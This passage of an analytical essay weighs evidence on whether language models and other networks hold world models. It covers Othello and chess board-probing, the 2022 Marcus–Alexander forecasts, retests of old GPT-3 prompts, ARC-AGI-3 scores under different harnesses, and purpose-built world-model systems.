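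Tehenan and colleagues therefore also examined how the relations were arranged. In a spatial model, "left" and "right" should correspond to opposite directions in the network's activity, and "diagonally above and right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right". When they reduced the activity to the few dimensions that best captured the relations, the sums for such diagonals were off by 6 degrees on average, compared with 67 degrees in the full activity (90 degrees would mean no connection). This spatial arrangement is therefore only part of what the network represents about these sentences.

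Finally, they asked the model where the object was and added one of the directions to its activity just before it answered. The answer matched the added direction in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% for "right", in 62% for "in front", and in 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" may be harder to change because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain why the rate for "behind" was much lower.

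This test also can't show whether the edit moved the cup in a model of the scene or only made the word "left" more likely. If it moved the cup, it should also change the model's answers to questions that don't use that word, such as which object someone would reach first from the door. Tehenan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only still scenes. They did not test whether the model can predict what happens when an object moves, so even a full success would have shown only that the model represents the state of a scene.

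### One network at two levels

The Othello network uses hundreds of rules of thumb, but it also has a board that researchers can read and edit, so people on different sides of the dispute can cite it. Quanta Magazine compares researchers looking for a world model, such as an Othello board, to people who look for an elephant and find only a bit of trunk here and a bit of leg there. This describes the rules of thumb but not the board, because editing one disc changes the network's moves to suit the whole altered position, which wouldn't happen if the pieces didn't fit together.

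The test in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is whether something inside the network represents the board as the game goes on. A network could pass by working out each board from the whole list of moves, without applying the rules one move at a time.

A computer chip can add even though it consists of simple switches, none of which represents addition. But a chip that gave the right answer only for common sums would consist of the same kind of switches. Finding small, local parts in a network is therefore no evidence of whether it has a world model or relies on heuristics.

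Whether heuristics form a world model depends on how they are connected. If the rules for locating the woman's clothes and the rules for planning her Friday use the same internal representation of the location, that representation works as a record, even if dozens of unreliable rules produced it. In the Othello network, the earlier layers mostly work out the state of the board, and the later ones mostly use it to find legal moves. This is a world model built out of heuristics, except where late-game shortcuts bypass the board.

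Alexander gives a similar answer in his February 2026 essay. He says that strange, low-level calculations underlie ordinary thinking in both people and language models, and compares Claude's twisted curves with the ring-shaped patterns that some researchers have reported in brain cells that track location. He argues that finding such calculations doesn't rule out a world model above them. He is right, but researchers still have to find one, as they did for the Othello board.

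Marcus wants to be able to locate where a machine stores all its information about Mr Thompson, and the procedure that updates it. In 2025 he called the Othello result the only solid case he had seen for a full world model of even modest complexity in such a system, though he also described the model as "alleged". He knew of no one who had systematically found one elsewhere, even in more complicated games. He overlooked work on chess. Cao and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers read and edited the representation of the board inside networks trained on chess.

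These studies weaken Marcus's complaint, because a probe does point to a record. Researchers can identify the pattern of activity that means B4 is "mine", and change it. But the record doesn't fully meet his definition of a world model, which requires persistence. The Othello network largely recomputes the board after each move. A database keeps a correction until someone changes it again, but in one example, when Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer of the network, the next layer changed it back. They had to repeat the edit in later layers.

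More importantly, nobody has shown anything comparable for Mr Thompson. The clearest records are in small networks trained on a single game or city, where researchers know in advance what to look for. In general language models, the studies described here found a character count and some directions in space. Marcus also concedes in a footnote that if "state" is defined broadly enough, perhaps any model would count, so it is more useful to ask which findings would change each side's mind.

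### Findings that would count against each view

The dry-cleaner story suggests a test of Marcus's claim. Researchers would look in a general language model for activity that represents where the clothes are, and change it to represent the sister's flat instead of the shop, without changing the text. If the model then gave new answers about where the woman should go, what she could wear on Friday and whom she should phone, it would have the kind of record he says is missing. The result would need to hold for many people and objects, and late in long stories, because Marcus expects such systems to lose track.

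The same experiment could count against Alexander's view that prediction builds world models. The edit might change the answer to "Where are the clothes?" but not the answer about the woman's plans. If this kept happening in models that normally answer both questions correctly, and no other edit changed both answers, the models would seem to have separate habits that produce consistent answers. A single failed edit would show much less, since researchers may have looked for the wrong thing, as happened with the first linear probes for Othello, which failed because they tested for black and white pieces.

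The Othello network is evidence against the claim that a world model is only a summary of behaviour, because changing one of the network's internal records changes which moves it chooses. The claim could still be true of people, or of language models on everyday subjects. Finding a part of the mechanism that represents a situation and controls several different responses to it would be evidence against the claim in those cases.

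Further work could also count against the view that the Othello network has a world model. If researchers erased all the information about the board from the network's activity and it still chose legal moves as reliably as before, that would show that the network carries this information without using it to choose legal moves. The edits make this result unlikely for most of the game, but the test could show how much the network relies on shortcuts near the end.

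## Whether later systems outgrew the errors, and what had to be added

In June 2022, Alexander and Marcus also made forecasts about the systems that would follow GPT-3. The silly mistakes they argued about are now much rarer, but the systems that avoid them aren't just bigger versions of GPT-3.

### The forecasts of 2022

Alexander ended his second essay with five forecasts. He gave a 97% chance that, before 2030, someone would produce a language model that even Marcus admitted was significantly better than those of 2022. He gave a 66% chance that, by the same deadline, a model would make "few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems", and suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old at such problems.

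The other three were about the first system that most people agree is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alexander gave a 90% chance that this system would descend from the deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) that produced GPT-3, a 66% chance that it would do so without a paradigm shift in which people deliberately added the symbolic systems Marcus favours, and a 40% chance that it would do so without any further paradigm shift.

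Each of these forecasts includes the one before it, so subtracting them gives a separate probability for each outcome. Alexander gave 24% to a descendant of deep learning with deliberately added symbols, 26% to a descendant that needed some other shift, and 10% to something that wasn't a descendant. Marcus compared his own 80% for symbols with "Alexander's 34%", which is the sum of the 24% and the 10% and is right only if everything in that 10% would use symbols.

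Marcus thought a shift was 90% likely, and put the chance of reaching AGI and dependable reasoning by scaling up existing kinds of network at less than 20%. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a distant successor to GPT-3, bigger but otherwise the same, could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell us when to laugh.

### Retesting the old prompts

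As evidence in *My Bet*, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed, and it got four of them clearly right. In a footnote to Marcus's reply, Davis objected that retesting only failures can't detect backsliding. It can also make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. If a model gets every prompt right half the time by luck, it will on average get half of its earlier failures right on a second attempt.

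Davis and Marcus therefore ran 80 prompts, almost the whole original set, on the newer version. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, and some answers got worse. One prompt described six frogs on a log, then two leaving and three joining. GPT-3's answer was seven in 2020, which is correct, but five in 2022. A model that succeeds half the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of six right, so Alexander's result was compatible with very little improvement.

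The kind of mistake did change, however, which the totals don't show. Davis and Marcus found far fewer bizarre answers, and their grading was strict. In one prompt, a restaurant forgot to bring a spoon for the soup. The model suggested asking the waiter for one or, failing that, for a fork or a straw, and they marked the answer as a failure because of the fork. Other errors were more serious. One prompt described a photograph that included both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. The model dated the photograph to 1928 or later, without noticing that it couldn't exist.

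The retest was also a poor test of Alexander's claim that increasing a model's size fixes such mistakes. The newer GPT-3 belonged to a family of models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so any improvement could have come from that training.

Alexander declined Marcus's bet about GPT-4 because he agreed that Marcus and Davis would still find plenty of failures. However, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 online post, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the old problems quoted in *My Bet*. Davis's objection can't explain this result, because a model with a 50% chance of success on each problem would get all 15 right only about once in 33,000 attempts.

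A more serious worry is that GPT-4 had seen the questions during training. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had put them in the training data on purpose. Another replied that the web pages containing the questions mostly quoted GPT-3's bad answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model better ones. GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded versions, which is encouraging, but a couple is too few to rule out memorization. Marcus had complained in 2022 that companies kept their training data secret, so outsiders couldn't check.

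The first of Alexander's forecasts has come true in substance, whether or not Marcus would agree, and the second is close to coming true. By the end of 2025, the best model had nearly caught up with people on SimpleBench's trick questions, but in 2026 several well-known models still advised people to walk to a car wash. If the standard is beating a child, Alexander has probably won already, though none of these tests included ten-year-olds. Making "few or no" errors is a harder standard, and models have until the end of 2029 to meet it.

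### Learning a game without instructions

Old prompts can't show whether a system can model something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a better test. The player gets no rules and no stated goal. It has to try actions, use the results to build a model of how the game changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

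People can solve all the games. The best language model at the release scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's rescoring in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs, so 62.7% isn't simply the share of games Astra solved.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue to use them. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

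| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The network is the same in both columns, and the adapter doesn't supply the rules or the goal, so Astra's lower score doesn't mean it couldn't work out how the games behave. It did much worse when it had to rely on its own notes, like a person who forgets everything between moves except what she has written down. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no notepad but could remember earlier moves, so in this respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

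Effort made a large difference on the standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. One explanation is that, with only notes to go on, Astra spent much of its reasoning working out things it had already worked out. This fits the token counts, since on games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapter.

Memory explains only part of the progress since March. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing the context tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, the model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But Astra did far better than the March models even on the standard harness, so the network itself must have improved too.

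Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the higher score depended on proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals can't use. This is a good reason not to rank companies by that score, but it matters less to whether this network can learn an unfamiliar game. A better reason for caution is that ARC Prize has published some of its games. The scores above come from hidden games, but a company can make those less unfamiliar to a model by training it on the public games or others like them.

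The most interesting result for the dispute is how few actions Astra needed. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. A system that tried moves until something worked would need that extra exploration. Astra seems to have learned what its actions did and then planned, as Daw's subjects did when they switched symbols after an unlikely win.

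These games are still much simpler than a kitchen or a courtroom. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite end. ARC Prize counts the result as meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

Newer results show the same pattern. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness in results that ARC Prize announced on December 4. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%. Even the best models therefore still score much lower when they have to decide what to write down.

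### Records that a model writes for itself

Astra's notes on these games look a lot like the records Marcus has asked for. ARC Prize describes a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes list the controls, or changes to make in order. Anyone can find an entry, read it and see when it changes.

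In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the guards' patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. Together these programs are a transition model in explicit code, and the network wrote it without anyone deciding in advance what the entries should be. Deciding on the entries had been the great difficulty with hand-built models such as SHRDLU's tabletop.

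The notes alone don't prove that Astra consulted them when choosing its moves. Claude described the schoolbook method of addition while using a different one, and a model could also keep tidy notes and ignore them. Researchers could test this by changing the recorded position between moves and checking whether the next move fits the false position. The programs are better evidence, if their output determined the moves.

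Other developers have built their systems around this kind of record. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, in which a language model can ask for a runnable model of the game, which the system tests against observations and then uses for planning. Its makers report 100% on the public games. Another entry, Retrodict, makes the model check each proposed rule against everything that has happened so far before it makes more moves. Developers can adjust their systems to the public games, so scores on them are weak evidence of how well a system would play new ones.

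A large language model isn't always essential either. In the summer, ARC Prize (2026) gave its first prize for open systems to one that used a small language model and treated each game as a programming problem. The team behind it, Tufa Labs, later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. Entries had to run offline, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

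### What changed besides size

Training changed a great deal between GPT-3 and Astra. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, explains how companies now use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts according to the rewards it gets. At first they mostly rewarded answers that people liked. Increasingly, they set tasks such as coding and mathematical proofs, check the answers automatically and reward the correct ones. The article credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers, although most of what the models know still comes from text people wrote.

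Models also learned to make better use of written intermediate steps. In 2022, people discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's results on some tests. Marcus told Davis about the method, and it failed on the first question Davis tried. He asked when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that it takes a few hours to bury a cow and nine months for a new one to be born, then answered nine months. Three years later, extra reasoning did help GPT-5 avoid illegal chess moves.

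The other two additions are tools for running code, which helped Gemini with long sums, and ways of keeping information outside the network, such as Astra's notes. All four changes arrived while networks and their training data were also growing. None of the tests described here compares Astra with an equally large network trained only to predict text, so they don't measure how much size contributed.

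### Whether the additions prove Marcus right

Marcus described much of this beforehand. In 2022, he wrote that he would count it as a paradigm shift if the field stopped simply scaling and made the language model one component of a larger system. As an example of another component, he gave a memory for symbolic statements that the system could write to and read from. He also praised an AI21 system that connected a language model to symbolic tools. A chatbot that runs Python and keeps notes fits his description quite well, since a programming language is a symbolic system and a variable in a program keeps its value until something changes it.

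According to this argument, companies spent years showing that scale wasn't enough and then quietly adopted the alternative. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support it, because Astra's result depended heavily on what information it could keep between moves. The chess results also support it, because illegal moves became rarer when ordinary software kept track of the board.

The reply is that engineers didn't add what Marcus said GPT-3 lacked, which was cognitive models of the world. Nobody gave Astra a model of the games. A Python interpreter contains no facts about mazes or guards, so the network still had to work out what was in the game, what mattered and how one thing affected another before it could write any of that down. Astra also reached 99.9% with its own saved reasoning, while the programs came from a different test. Reinforcement learning changes the connections in the same network rather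 than adding a separate database.

This reply is persuasive about what was missing. Most of the modelling seems to happen in the network, and the tools and memory make it more dependable. But the reply doesn't support the claim in the title of Alexander's first post, that size solves the mistakes. Marcus was right that the companies would do more than enlarge GPT-3, but his doubts about what such networks could learn to represent look too strong.

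The two men's bets about paradigm shifts can't be settled yet, because they depend on a system that most people agree is an AGI. Live Science reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people may look back on Astra as that system, but there is no such agreement.

| Forecast | Chance given in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better language model before 2030 | Alexander 97% | Met in substance |
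| Few or no embarrassing practical errors before 2030 | Alexander 66% | Close, but not clearly met |
| AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | Alexander 90% | Open, though today's leading systems do |
| AGI will need added symbolic systems | Marcus 80%, Alexander 24% to 34% | Open, and depends on whether code tools count |
| AGI will need a paradigm shift | Marcus 90%, Alexander 60% | Open, and depends on the definition |

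Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, the last two rows might stay undecided, because the same machine could win the bet for Alexander by his standard and for Marcus by his. Alexander allowed for whatever a model needed to do more than handle short pieces of text, including sensors and larger attention windows, which let it take in more text at once. Memory between moves could easily count as one of these additions. He also said that the system's "brain" should not differ from those of 2022 much more than those differed from the ones of 2015. But the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, dates from 2017, so his standard permits another change as big as that one, and nothing described here is nearly that big. By Marcus's standard, a language model with a symbolic notebook is already a shift.

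Even a clear result would be weaker evidence about their judgement than one might expect. If AGI turns out to need a shift, Marcus will have given the right answer 1.5 times the probability that Alexander did, but if it doesn't, Alexander will have given the right answer four times the probability that Marcus did. Marcus took the greater risk because he was so confident. People who run AI companies are still unsure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recently put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, according to Transformer.

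### Systems built to model the world

Some researchers aren't waiting to see what language models learn, and are building world models directly. Their systems differ mainly in what they predict.

Google's Genie 3 predicts pictures. Given a text description of a place, it produces a realistic scene that a person or a program can move around in. The publication Transformer reports that programs can walk and jump there but do little else, and only for a few minutes. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has a similar system called the Real-Time Frame Model. The company wrote that both systems produce "what a viewer would see, not what is".

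A video system could show the suit on the dry cleaner's rail, turn to the window and turn back to an empty rail, with each picture looking convincing. To keep the suit in place, the system needs a state representation that includes objects that are out of view. Video alone doesn't guarantee one, just as good predictions of taxi turns didn't guarantee a map.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts compressed descriptions, as LeCun recommends. A robot using a version of it followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. This is closer to planning with a transition model, but so far it works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to extend this approach, eventually to abstract goals such as entering a new market, but has not yet achieved this.

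There is no sign yet that any of these systems beats language models at common-sense reasoning. Most of them can't take the same tests, because they produce video or movements rather than answers. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company called Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". LeCun and others left language models because they doubted that scaling was enough, but their alternatives will also need a lot of scaling. To improve, these systems need far more data, ideally first-person films of everyday tasks, so start-ups now pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

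The survey *World Models* adds that researchers evaluate these systems in many incompatible ways, and that small errors in their predictions build up over time. The falling-ball films from Ludwin-Peery and colleagues' study would make a useful common test. A video model could continue each film from where it stops, a language model that accepts images could predict what will happen, and researchers could compare both with people's answers. Language models have had trouble matching people's judgements about block towers, so a purpose-built system has the best chance of outperforming them on physical scenes. It would have no obvious advantage on the bathing suit example, where the difficulty is social.

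A few companies are trying something closer to what Marcus recommends. Unreasonable Labs combines language models with a symbolic procedure because its co-founder Yuan Cao believes language models alone can't produce truly new ideas. The company says that in an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced similar designs that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists have published papers about such lattices for decades, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary.
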